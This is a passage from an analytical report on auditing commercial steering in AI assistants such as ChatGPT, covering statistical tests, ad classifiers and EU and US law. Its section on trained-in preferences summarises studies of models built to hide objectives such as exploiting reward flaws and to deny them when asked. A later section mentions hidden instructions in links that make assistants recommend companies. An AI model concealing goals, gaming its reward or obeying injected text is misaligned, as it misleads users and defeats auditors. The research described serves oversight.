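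Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant focuses on either water consumption or repair costs. It recommends the dishwasher in 40% of the answers about water and 10% of those about repairs. If 30% of its answers focus on water, the overall rate is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 19%. If a sponsor raises the share about water to 60%, the overall rate rises to 28%, although the rate within each topic stays the same. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare what the answers discuss and leave out with and without the sponsor's influence. Qiu and Mei note that existing quality measures mostly catch distorted facts and overlook missing alternatives.

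Most evidence of behavioural redirection is outside the answer. An auditor would need to know which link the user followed or which tool the assistant called, and what would have happened without the commercial interest. Qiu and Mei mention Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions, which the company has reportedly phased out, as one of the few deployed examples of such redirection.

Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to detect lasting changes in their preferences, and compare them with a similar group whose assistant had no commercial inputs. They would also have to account for the ads both groups saw elsewhere. A new test account can't replace these people because it has no history in which a preference could have developed.

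An outsider with nothing but answers can therefore study mentions and, with more effort, framing.

### How many answers a test takes

Even a simple count of mentions can require a lot of data. Statisticians estimate the number of answers needed in each arm, with and without the sponsor, from the two mention rates p₁ and p₂:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 reflects two common choices: a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, counting differences in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. For a rise from 20% to 25%, the result is 7.85 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,100 answers per arm. The rates in this table are purely illustrative:

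| Mention rate without sponsor | With sponsor | Answers needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | about 1,100 |
| 20% | 21% | about 25,600 |
| 20% | 20.5% | about 101,000 |

The small average effect in the last row could come from a strong effect on a few people. If a sponsor raised the rate by five points in only a tenth of conversations, such as those that mention a newborn, the average across all conversations would rise by half a point. An auditor who sampled all kinds of conversations would then need about 101,000 answers per arm. An auditor who guessed the right group could pose only as new parents and would need 1,100 per arm. But testing twenty groups at the 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average even if no sponsor had influenced the answers, so the auditor would have to use a stricter threshold or confirm each result with new answers.

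Collecting the answers also takes time. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent at most 150 queries every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the providers' defences against bots. At that rate, collecting two arms of 1,100 answers each takes less than two days, while two arms of 101,000 each take about five and a half months. Using more accounts would speed this up, if the provider tolerated it.

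The formula also assumes that the answers are independent and that both arms contain the same mix of questions. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) found that the odds of an assistant naming a given brand were 70% higher for exploratory questions than for direct ones, and 27% lower for requests for a comparison. An auditor who asked more exploratory questions in one arm could mistake the effect of the questions for that of a sponsor. Asking one question 1,100 times avoids this problem, but the result applies only to that question.

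Answers to the same question also vary. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions, three times each. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, at least one of the three answers called a product "best" and at least one did not. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which proposes a standard procedure for repeated brand queries, notes that the literature offers no guidance on how many observations are enough for different purposes.

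### Substitutes for the missing baseline

The calculation requires both sets of answers, but an outside auditor can collect only those the assistant produces now, with whatever commercial inputs it has. The auditor can use several substitutes for the missing set, but each can mislead.

A difference between today's ChatGPT and a version from before it carried ads may not come from advertising, because ordinary training can also change a model's brand preferences considerably. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) examined three openly published models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Parikh gave each copy short lists of brands and measured how strongly it preferred the brand that current models tend to recommend, such as Brooks for running shoes, over the one they name first, such as Nike. Preference training, the stage that teaches a model which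 of two answers is better, moved the models towards the recommended brands by 11 to 24 percentage points, without any sign of a sponsor.

Older model versions also become unavailable. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, tested GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT in April 2026, but it was no longer available there when they returned in early August. An auditor who had not saved enough answers by then could not collect more. The five-and-a-half-month test described above might not finish before the model changed.

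**Paid plans.** Only ChatGPT's Free and Go plans carry ads. If their answers differ from those on the more expensive plans, the cause may be the model rather than the ads, because the plans can offer different models. In Pu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.3 Instant was the default for everybody, but subscribers could also choose GPT-5.4 Thinking. Even with the same model, a commission or a bias in the product search could steer answers equally on plans with and without ads, so comparing them would show no difference.

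Comparing two free accounts, one with ads and one that has opted out of them, would probably keep more things equal than comparing a free account with a paid one. It would still miss any influence that the opt-out doesn't turn off.

If ChatGPT recommends a brand far more often than rival assistants do, that alone doesn't show commercial influence, because assistants differ for many reasons. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of the website domains they displayed for the same shopping question, and none in 76.7% of comparisons. Some of that difference may come from the companies' different search systems and licensing deals.

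Models from rival companies can agree without being neutral. Parikh asked 102 models for recommendations in 42 product categories and found that they tended to recommend the same brands. A bias they had all acquired would look like a neutral consensus. Each company may also have an interest in its models recommending its own products. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models did so in 15%. This could be a commercial preference or a side effect of training a model to identify and describe itself. Google's models, by contrast, recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

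Developers can send requests to a model from their own software through a programming interface, or API, which bypasses the consumer app. If an auditor uses the API's answers as a baseline without commercial inputs, any differences in the app's answers may not come from those inputs, because the app also adds operator instructions, a search system, memory and other parts that the API lacks or handles differently.

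Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the API less than a third of a second after receiving the app's answer. On average, the app and API answers shared only 12% of their displayed domains for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Part of this low overlap is ordinary variation between answers, which Pu and colleagues measured separately using health questions. They found that repeated GPT-5.4 answers through the same channel shared about 39% of their domains, while app and API answers shared 29.8%, so chance reduced the overlap more than the change of channel did.

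Wang and colleagues compared app and API answers on seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using nine standard tests, most of which had nothing to do with products. The API answers were 3.4 points more accurate on average, and for one model on one test the gap was 19 points. The researchers tried to reproduce the app's behaviour by adding publicly circulated operator instructions and by changing the randomness and reasoning settings, but neither closed the gap. The tests measured accuracy rather than brand mentions, but the result suggests that a five-point difference in brand mentions between app and API could easily have a cause other than commercial influence.

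An auditor also can't measure the gap once and subtract it from later results. Pu and colleagues found that the app's answers were easier to read than the API's with GPT-5.3 but harder with GPT-5.4.

Once ChatGPT has an ad library, auditors could see when each campaign started and test whether advertisers' mention rates rise at that point more than those of similar companies that don't advertise. This comparison would help separate the effect of ads from that of a model update, which would usually affect both groups. But companies often advertise when they launch a product, and the launch also brings reviews that the assistant may find, so mentions could rise even if the ads had no influence.

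An auditor could avoid that problem by buying ads for a product in randomly chosen weeks and comparing how often the assistant recommends it in weeks with and without ads. The auditor would control one commercial input, as in the YouTube test campaign. This could test whether buying ads makes the assistant recommend the product more often, at least in the short term. It couldn't detect a provider favouring its own shop, and it would probably miss effects that build up slowly through training.

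### Persuasion without a sponsor

Without a baseline, an auditor can't infer much from persuasive language in an answer, because models use it all the time. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models about marketing, politics, mental health and everyday explanations. In the conversations used for the main audit, they didn't ask the models to persuade anyone, yet 7,654 of the 7,657 replies examined contained at least one persuasive technique. On Reddit, 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same topics did.

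The figure for models is so high partly because the broad definition includes logical appeals, which appeared in 68.9% of their replies. Giving reasons is part of giving useful advice. A language model also labelled the replies, and the replication of the flight experiment showed how much the choice of such a judge can affect the results. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a reply can contain a persuasive technique without persuading anyone. A tool that flagged every reply containing a persuasive technique would flag nearly all of them.

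The mix of techniques could be more informative. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, framing became 18.4 percentage points more common, while invitations to reflect fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%. An auditor could watch for a similar change in a live assistant. But the mix also varied between models and topics, so a change might result from a model update. The researchers also asked for persuasion openly, while a real sponsor might want a gentler tone.

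ChatGPT's ordinary shopping advice is already emphatic. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 79% of its answers that recommended products used the wording of a first-person preference, such as "my pick", compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. OpenAI may have chosen this style because users like it. The style could make any future steering more effective, but it isn't evidence that steering has happened.

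### Software that looks for woven-in ads

Several research groups have trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to recognise promotion inside an answer. In *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*, Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues (2024) created an early set of examples by using software to insert ads into answers from conversational search engines.

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested how well such classifiers cope when advertisers try to avoid them. They trained seven classifiers on a larger collection, then had language models write new ads for the same products in four styles. The ads were either overt or covert, and appealed either to emotions or to reason. A covert, rational ad might mention a dishwasher in passing as one sensible option and add that it uses little water. The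 table gives the share of ads that three of the classifiers caught:

| Classifier | Ads similar to the training examples | Covert, rational ads written by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, a light method that considers each sentence alone | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| MiniLM, which judges pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| ModernBERT, which judges each token in the context of the full answer | 99.8% | 98.9% |

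The best classifier performs very well on styles it was not trained on. The lighter classifiers, which would run more easily on a phone, fail badly when the style changes.

Even the best classifier might produce mostly false alarms in real use. Its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about ten of the 4,316 answers without ads, or 0.2%. Nearly a third of all answers in the test contained an ad, so these errors hardly mattered. If only one answer in 1,000 contained an ad, the classifier would wrongly flag roughly two answers for every real ad. It could still help in choosing which answers to investigate, but its results would not be proof against a company.

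The ads in the test may also have been easier to detect than other kinds. The researchers gave a model a finished answer and told it to insert a promotion without changing the rest, so a classifier may partly be recognising where the text was inserted. An answer that a sponsor influenced from the start would have no such insertion point, and Heineking and colleagues leave that case to future work. If an answer steers users by leaving out a rival's product, it may contain no promotional passage to detect.

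A classifier can't detect whether anyone paid for a recommendation, because a paid recommendation and an unpaid one can be identical. Training it better on texts alone won't remove this limit.

### Preferences trained into the model

If a provider trained a model to favour a brand, the preference would be spread across the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. An auditor would find no operator instruction to favour the brand.

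Researchers have studied a similar problem by training models to have secrets and asking others to discover them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Access seems to have mattered. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send it requests did not. Only one team had such restricted access, so skill or luck could also explain its failure.

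Sheshadri and colleagues made such tests repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked. The agent questioned each model and then made up to ten guesses about its behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right, and the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary chat.

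One of the 14 behaviours was subtle self-promotion, which the agent reliably found through chat because it appeared in ordinary replies. The agent rarely found another behaviour without special tools, because the model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. A model trained to recommend a sponsor's dishwasher in every conversation would resemble the first case, and one that did so only for new parents would resemble the second.

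The best tools automatically generated many varied prompts, such as prompts to make the model continue raw text instead of replying to a user. This approach raised the success rate to 58%. Consumer apps generally don't allow such requests, so an auditor would need more than an ordinary account, even though the method doesn't involve looking inside the model.

Tools that examined or changed the model's internal activity did worse overall, although they helped with some models. This may be due more to those particular tools than to the limits of internal access. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) applied an improved method for pushing a model's internal activity towards honesty to some of the same models. With this method, the agent found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 42% to 44% without it.

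These success rates don't carry over directly to a commercial audit. The agent knew that every model had a hidden behavior, while a real auditor has to consider that there may be nothing to find. The rates also varied widely with how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

Goyal and colleagues help explain when an auditor needs deeper access to a model and when more answers are enough. In one of their tests, an auditing program estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditing program improved the estimate much more than access to the model's internals did, because the outputs already contained the relevant information. Measuring how often an assistant mentions a brand is a similar task.

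In another test, a dishonest developer replied to some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries, but did better with access to the model's internal layers. The models in both tests were small classifiers, not chat assistants, but a provider could similarly deceive an auditor by supplying answers from a system with less commercial influence than the one its customers use.

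The third test measured how well a detector could tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. On average, detectors trained on 100 examples with access to one internal layer did slightly better than those trained on 3,000 examples without internal access. But the detectors were trained on only one kind of lie. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 on that kind to 0.67 on others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on known cases of commercial steering might similarly miss a new kind.

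Training data may not reveal where a preference came from either. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers from one model's preference training for requests for advice in the relevant product categories. The preferred answers named the recommended brands only three times. Parikh suspects that the preferences came from other AI models that had helped judge which answers were better. In one case where GPT-4o had rated the answers, training moved the model's choices about 8 points towards the brands that a later version of GPT-4o recommended.

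Nothing suggests that anybody paid for these preferences. But if a model can come to favour a brand from training data that hardly mentions it, an auditor who searched the data for a sponsor's name could find nothing and wrongly clear the provider. Even complete access to a model might show only that it favours one dishwasher maker. To find out whether the maker paid for this, the auditor would also need the provider's contracts and its records of who chose the training data and why.

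## How far present law reaches into generated answers

An outside auditor can read a provider's contracts and training records only if the provider shares them voluntarily or a law requires it to. For ChatGPT, the main law of this kind in the EU will be the DSA. Lawmakers adopted the DSA in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and lawyers now disagree about how much of an assistant's output the law covers.

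### A chatbot classed as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 31 August 2026 and explained its decision in two sentences. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", which makes it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. The DSA's definition allows for this reading because it covers services that let people search, in principle, all websites, and the results may come "in any format". Olaizola Rosenblat notes that OpenAI did not contest the label.

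OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to March 2026, counting only people who used ChatGPT's search function (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing how companies calculate them (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). OpenAI's help page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to September. Both figures are so far above the 45 million threshold that a dispute over the method would hardly matter.

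The Commission's announcement gives OpenAI four months from notification to meet the additional duties, "i.e. by January 2027". News reports differ on the deadline. Stanciuc gives the end of November, which would be only three months, and Rijo gives the end of December. In late November, OpenAI's help page explained how to report illegal content and how authorities could contact the company, but it mentioned no ad library, which was not yet required. It is unclear whether the first version of the library will include ads that ran in Europe between August and December and then stopped.

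Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that large AI models could come under the DSA if a company built them into a service already on the Commission's list of very large services. This would apply to Google's AI Overviews, which are part of Google Search, and to Grok inside X. The separate Gemini app, Claude and Perplexity were not among the 28 services on that list after the August decision, so Article 39 did not require their providers to keep an ad library.

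### Duties for platforms and duties for search engines

A service's legal classification matters because some of the advertising rules in the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) apply only to online platforms, which store information from their users and spread it to the public at the users' request. These rules are in a section headed "Additional provisions applicable to providers of online platforms". The section does not cover search engines unless a provision names them.

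| DSA article | Duty | Applies to ChatGPT as a very large search engine |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | No deceptive interface design | no |
| 26 | Label each ad, name the payer, explain the targeting; no ads based on profiling with sensitive data | no |
| 27 | State the main parameters of recommender systems | no |
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | yes |
| 37 | Yearly independent audit | yes |
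| 38 | Offer a recommender option without profiling | yes |
| 39 | Public ad library | yes |
| 40 | Data for regulators and researchers | yes |

One provision in the platform section, the duty to publish user numbers, does name search engines, so it is harder to argue that lawmakers forgot to include them in Articles 26 and 27.

From January, anyone should be able to look up who paid for an ad in ChatGPT, but a user who sees the ad has no right under Article 26 to an explanation of why it appeared. OpenAI labels its ads and offers explanations anyway. It could change those explanations without breaching Article 26, although other laws require it to identify ads as ads.

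The DSA's ban on ads that profile people using sensitive data leaves a more serious gap. The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* points out that people tell a chatbot things they would never type into a search box, but the ban covers a category that ChatGPT is not in. Sandro Gozi, a liberal member of the European Parliament, asked whether existing EU rules could prevent such targeting, according to MLex's *OpenAI ads’ use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026). Data protection law still applies, and it generally requires explicit consent or another specific justification for using information about someone's health, religion or sexual orientation, but it has no flat ban like the DSA's on ads that use such profiles.

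Article 38 applies, but nobody has settled what it means for a conversation. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks ChatGPT's memory of earlier sessions should count as profiling, so letting users switch it off and open a temporary chat could satisfy the article. Even then, someone may reveal their job, illness and politics within a single session, and the assistant can use them in the next answer. Removing that information would make the assistant nearly useless. Neither setting removes commercial inputs, either. If the product search ranked one dishwasher maker's products higher as a bonus, this would work just as well on a user without a profile.

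### Four tests of the word "advertisement"

An ad library contains only what the law counts as an advertisement. Article 3(r) of the DSA defines an advertisement as information that is designed to promote somebody's message, for commercial purposes or not, and that an online platform presents on its online interface "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information".

Read literally, the words "online platform" in the DSA's definition of an advertisement exclude everything on a search engine. But Article 39 expressly requires very large search engines to keep ad libraries, which would then always be empty. The DSA's definition of a recommender system has the same flaw, although Article 38 applies to search engines too. A court would probably treat both as loose drafting. The definition's condition about payment will decide most cases.

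A labelled card below an answer clearly belongs in the ad library, because an advertiser such as a dishwasher maker pays OpenAI to show it. But a model writes the card's introduction, and the law does not settle whether the library entry must include every version of that text. The same question is harder for OpenAI's sponsored agents, because the promotion may be a whole conversation and may contain personal data, which the library must leave out.

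OpenAI may also resist publishing advertisers' context hints. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that these hints would show whether a company can ask for its ads to be shown to people describing health symptoms. Article 39 requires publication of the main targeting parameters for ads aimed at "particular groups of recipients", and OpenAI could reply that a hint selects a topic rather than a group of people. That reply seems weak because people discussing infertility are a group in any ordinary sense, and Google's library already lists contextual signals among an ad's targeting criteria.

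Suppose the dishwasher maker pays the provider €2 each time an answer names its machine. The definition does not require a box, label or other format, so the sentence with the paid mention should count as an advertisement and enter the library. Steering that adds nothing to the answer fits the definition much less well. If the maker pays for the answer to leave out a rival, there is no promotional information to record. If the maker pays for a higher position in the product search, the provider could argue that it sold a place in a list and that the payment did not determine what the model then wrote. A regulator could reply that ordinary search ads are also paid positions.

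An affiliate link is harder to classify because the money comes from a sale. If every shop pays the same 4% commission and the assistant ignores commissions when it ranks dishwashers, the payment is not "specifically" for promoting any of them, and the link would probably stay out of the library. If a shop that pays 8% appears higher, the extra commission looks more like payment for promotion. An outsider who sees only the link can't tell these arrangements apart. The payment may also go to someone other than the company that runs the assistant. Many of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues found in tools for AI agents were affiliate links belonging to the tool's operator. When such a link appears in a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI has presented it without being paid, and the definition seems to be written for cases where the service showing the ad receives the payment.

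If a provider favours its own shop, the library would have no entry for that promotion, because nobody pays for it. That might change if the shop were a separate company in the same group and paid an internal fee, so whether the public sees an entry could depend on an accounting decision.

### Chat without a web search

The main dispute about the designation is whether the DSA's strictest duties cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Asking which dishwashers are in stock will probably trigger a search, but asking whether to repair an old dishwasher or replace it may get an answer from the model alone. A bias toward buying would matter at least as much in that answer.

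The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on Politico's reporting, describes a narrow reading of the DSA. Under this reading, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA for the European Parliament, called ChatGPT "much more than a search engine" and was worried that the strongest obligations do not cover risks from the chatbot itself. She asked the Commission to clarify the rules.

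The narrow view has some support in the texts. Under Recital 15 of the DSA, the rules apply only to those of a provider's services that fall within their scope. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists "ChatGPT Search" and "ChatGPT" as two services. After the designation, a spokesperson told PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" (*ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*). Snapchat is also a precedent, since the Commission designated its social network but not its private messages, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out.

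The Commission, however, designated ChatGPT by name and did not separate its functions. In its announcement, it also claimed the power to investigate "any related system". That phrase echoes Article 34, which requires a very large service to assess the risks from its design and functioning and from its related systems, including algorithms. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as such a system. They add that even if that argument fails, the assessment must examine how the model's training and the ranking of its output affect the information people receive. The same model writes both kinds of answer, so it would be difficult to assess one properly without learning much about the other.

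This second argument looks sound, but it has limited consequences for commercial steering. It would bring the model into OpenAI's risk assessment and the yearly audit of that assessment, and open it to study by vetted researchers. It would not bring ads shown below ordinary chat answers into the ad library. Article 39 itself is the better basis for that, because it covers ads that a search engine presents on its online interface, and ChatGPT's search answers and chat answers appear in the same app, often in the same conversation.

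Separating answers that use search from those that don't would also be awkward in practice, because ChatGPT now determines automatically when to search. If only answers that used search counted, users would not always know which rules applied, and an auditor would need a record of every search to decide which ads belonged in the library.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT should be classified as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, because it stores what users enter and also their custom GPTs, versions of the assistant that people configure for a purpose and can share. If it counted as a platform, Articles 26 and 27 would apply. OpenAI appears to accept a small part of this argument, since its transparency report covers the public catalogue of GPTs and cites reporting and complaint rules that apply to platforms. But under recital 15, the platform rules might then apply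 only to the catalogue and not to the answer about dishwashers.

The Next Web argues that a platform label would also have shielded OpenAI from liability, because platforms are generally not liable for illegal content from users until they know about it. This danger seems smaller than the article suggests, because Recital 18 excludes the provider's own information from this protection, and a recommendation written by OpenAI's model is hard to describe as a user's content. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, told Politico that ChatGPT also resembles a publisher of its own material, a role for which the DSA has no category.

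When lawyers were giving these opinions in early September, the Commission had not published the full designation decision. The decision's text, or the first formal request for information to OpenAI, should show which reading the Commission favours, but only the EU's courts can settle the matter.

### What consumer law adds

The DSA leaves EU consumer law in force, and consumer law covers more of the four cases. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always illegal. One is using editorial content in the media to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for the promotion. A 2019 amendment added another, showing search results without clearly disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them, which could easily include the order and emphasis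 in a generated answer. The amendment's preamble treats a higher commission in return for a better position as an indirect payment, so the rule covers the shop that pays 8%.

This list helps authorities because they don't have to prove any effect on customers. They have to show that a payment existed and that the assistant did not disclose it. They don't need to compare the assistant's answers with a no-sponsor baseline, which is hard for outsiders to do.

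The list does not cover a provider favouring its own shop, because no payment is involved. An authority would have to rely on the directive's general rule against hiding commercial intent, and show that the omission was likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Experiments like Salvi and colleagues' book study could help show this, though a court might want evidence about the actual assistant. The older E-Commerce Directive also requires online services to make commercial communications recognisable and to identify on whose behalf they appear, and its definition of these communications includes promotion of a company's own goods.

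Two other EU laws deal with self-preferencing more directly. A 2019 regulation on fairness toward business users requires search engines to describe their main ranking parameters and any different treatment of their own products. These disclosures would partly make up for the missing Article 27, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a simplification package. The Digital Markets Act goes further and forbids the largest companies, called "gatekeepers", from ranking their own products above similar ones from others. It already applies to Google Search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that OpenAI could become a gatekeeper too, now that the Commission treats ChatGPT as a search engine, but the tests for gatekeeper status are more demanding.

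Consumer law is weaker as a source of evidence. It forbids providers from hiding payments but does not require a public record of them or a log of what went into each answer. An authority usually needs a complaint or a leak before it knows what to ask for, but people in the experiments rarely noticed when a sponsor had influenced the advice. However, courts and authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for its factual claims. OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers is such a claim, so a consumer authority could ask the company for evidence without first finding a biased answer.

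### The AI Act and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

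An assistant that secretly steered readers toward a free novel would fall well short of this. Steering people in financial distress toward payday loans, as most models did in Wu and colleagues' test, would be a much stronger case. The act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to their economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Steering someone toward a dishwasher that costs €150 too much falls between these cases, and is probably lawful if only one customer is affected.

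The act's rules on automatic logs could help an auditor, but they apply only to systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or assessing creditworthiness. A general shopping assistant is normally not in that class. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. According to The Next Web, the Commission began enforcing these duties at the end of August 2026, and an expert group named large-scale manipulation among the main risks, alongside weapons and loss of control. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now complained that this guidance pays more attention to existential risks than to fundamental rights. Product advice that slightly favors a sponsor is unlikely to rank high among such systemic risks.

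The planned Digital Fairness Act would be a more natural place for rules on promotion woven into generated answers. The Commission wants it to address manipulative design, influencer marketing and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate the text, so the Act will not apply to any assistant for some time.

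### Disguised advertising in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the DSA's ad library. It relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 2015 policy on deceptively formatted advertising, an ad in any form is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about its commercial nature or source. An undisclosed paid mention in an answer would fit that description well.

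The FTC's Endorsement Guides are the closest rules for affiliate links. Under them, someone who recommends a product must clearly disclose any connection to the seller that the audience would not expect and that could affect how much they trust the recommendation. The FTC wrote the guides with reviewers, celebrities and influencers in mind, and it is uncertain whether a language model can be an endorser. The provider's responsibility is easier to establish. In 2023, FTC staff advised companies that people should know when an AI product steers them toward something because of a commercial relationship.

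A 2024 FTC rule forbids a business to misrepresent a site or organisation it controls as a source of independent opinions about products that include its own. The rule might apply to a provider whose assistant favours the provider's own shop. OpenAI calls ChatGPT's replies "independent answers" to distinguish them from sponsored conversations. If OpenAI sold its own products and secretly favoured them, that phrase could be evidence against it. The FTC can demand internal documents in an investigation, but it would need some reason to open one, and the public would normally see those documents only if the case reached a court or a settlement.

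## What assistants would have to record, and who would need access

Qiu and Mei set three practical conditions for trustworthy commercial influence. Users, auditors or regulators must be able to find out whether and where a commercial interest intervened, estimate how the answer would have differed without it, and discount, refuse or reverse its effects. All three conditions are hard to meet without a log of what went into each answer, and neither the DSA nor EU consumer law requires one.

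Auditors of ad libraries, feeds and assistants have repeatedly got stuck because a particular piece of information was missing. Those gaps show fairly precisely what a log would have to contain.

### The record of one answer

Suppose an assistant answers the question about a quiet 45-centimetre dishwasher and puts brand A first. The table shows what the provider could record about that answer and the problem that makes each item necessary. The entries are invented.

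| What to record | Invented entry | Why auditors need it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, printed under the answer | 7F3K-92QD | Researchers could match only 189 of 3,500 YouTube ads to a single library entry |
| Model version, random settings, experimental group | version of 3 November, temperature 0.7, group 12 | Updates change a model's brand preferences, and answers vary between runs |
| Operator instructions in force | "Prefer our partner brands where suitable" | Users and outside auditors can't see these instructions |
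| Memory used, and its source | "has a newborn", from a chat in October | Models changed their advice according to clues about income |
| Documents and products retrieved, with scores before and after commercial weighting | brand A 0.71, then 0.78; brand B 0.74, unchanged | A neutral comparison doesn't help if the search has dropped the better product |
| Tools available and called, what the assistant sent, what came back | one shop's search called; two items returned, one of them paid | Only 9.3% of the ads found in tool results had a "sponsored" label |
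| Ads considered, ad shown, whether the answering model saw any | four considered, one shown, none seen | Layout checks can't test whether ads influence answers |
| Payer, commission, and who chose the audience | brand A's maker pays 8% of each sale; the provider chose the audience | Advertisers declare the payer themselves, and Google's library credited an advertiser with choices it had not made |
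| Text the user saw, kept apart from the model's reasoning | the answer and its product cards | Software mistook private reasoning for disclosure to the customer |

Without the commercial weighting, brand B would have ranked first, with a score of 0.74 to brand A's 0.71. A 10% bonus for brand A's higher commission raises its score to 0.78 and reverses the order. Qiu and Mei note that outside auditors usually can't see such scores. The list should also include products the model didn't receive, because if the search sends it only ten machines, a bonus that lifts one into the top ten pushes another out.

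An assistant's choice of tool can exclude competitors more completely than a biased search engine does. The search engine still lists a rival further down the page, but an assistant that calls only one shop's software gets no results from other shops. The record therefore needs to include the tools the assistant could have called as well as those it did.

The record also needs to include the origin of each piece of text. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft report about companies that hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" links to make assistants recommend them. When someone clicks such a link, the assistant may receive the company's instruction as though it were the user's own question.

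The record should include technical settings. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes a chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day in a regulated field. Its operator had set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0.7, but did not log it for each request. Two people could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, and nothing in the log would distinguish the two cases. The operator also rebuilt the document collection every week. After three rebuilds in six weeks, the chatbot's hallucination rate on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. An auditor who saw a brand's mentions change after such a rebuild might wrongly blame a sponsor, so the record should also include the version of the product database.

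A provider that keeps its ads in a separate box would still need to log commercial data about its answers, though it may object that there is nothing to record. If the separation works, most of the commercial fields will be empty, which makes them easy to keep and supports the company's promise. The advertising software also classifies the conversation in ways that the box does not reveal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*, reports that guardrails check whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable before a visual ad appears. In its ad policy, as quoted by Snyder, OpenAI also promises to keep ads away from "emotionally reliant contexts" and "sensitive user journeys". Without a log of each classification and any ad that followed, nobody could check how often ads appeared in conversations about bereavement.

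### Commercial aims in training

A record of one answer can't show why the model was more likely to recommend a particular brand before the conversation began, and searching the training data for the brand's name may find nothing. The provider would therefore need to record the commercial aims behind the model's training.

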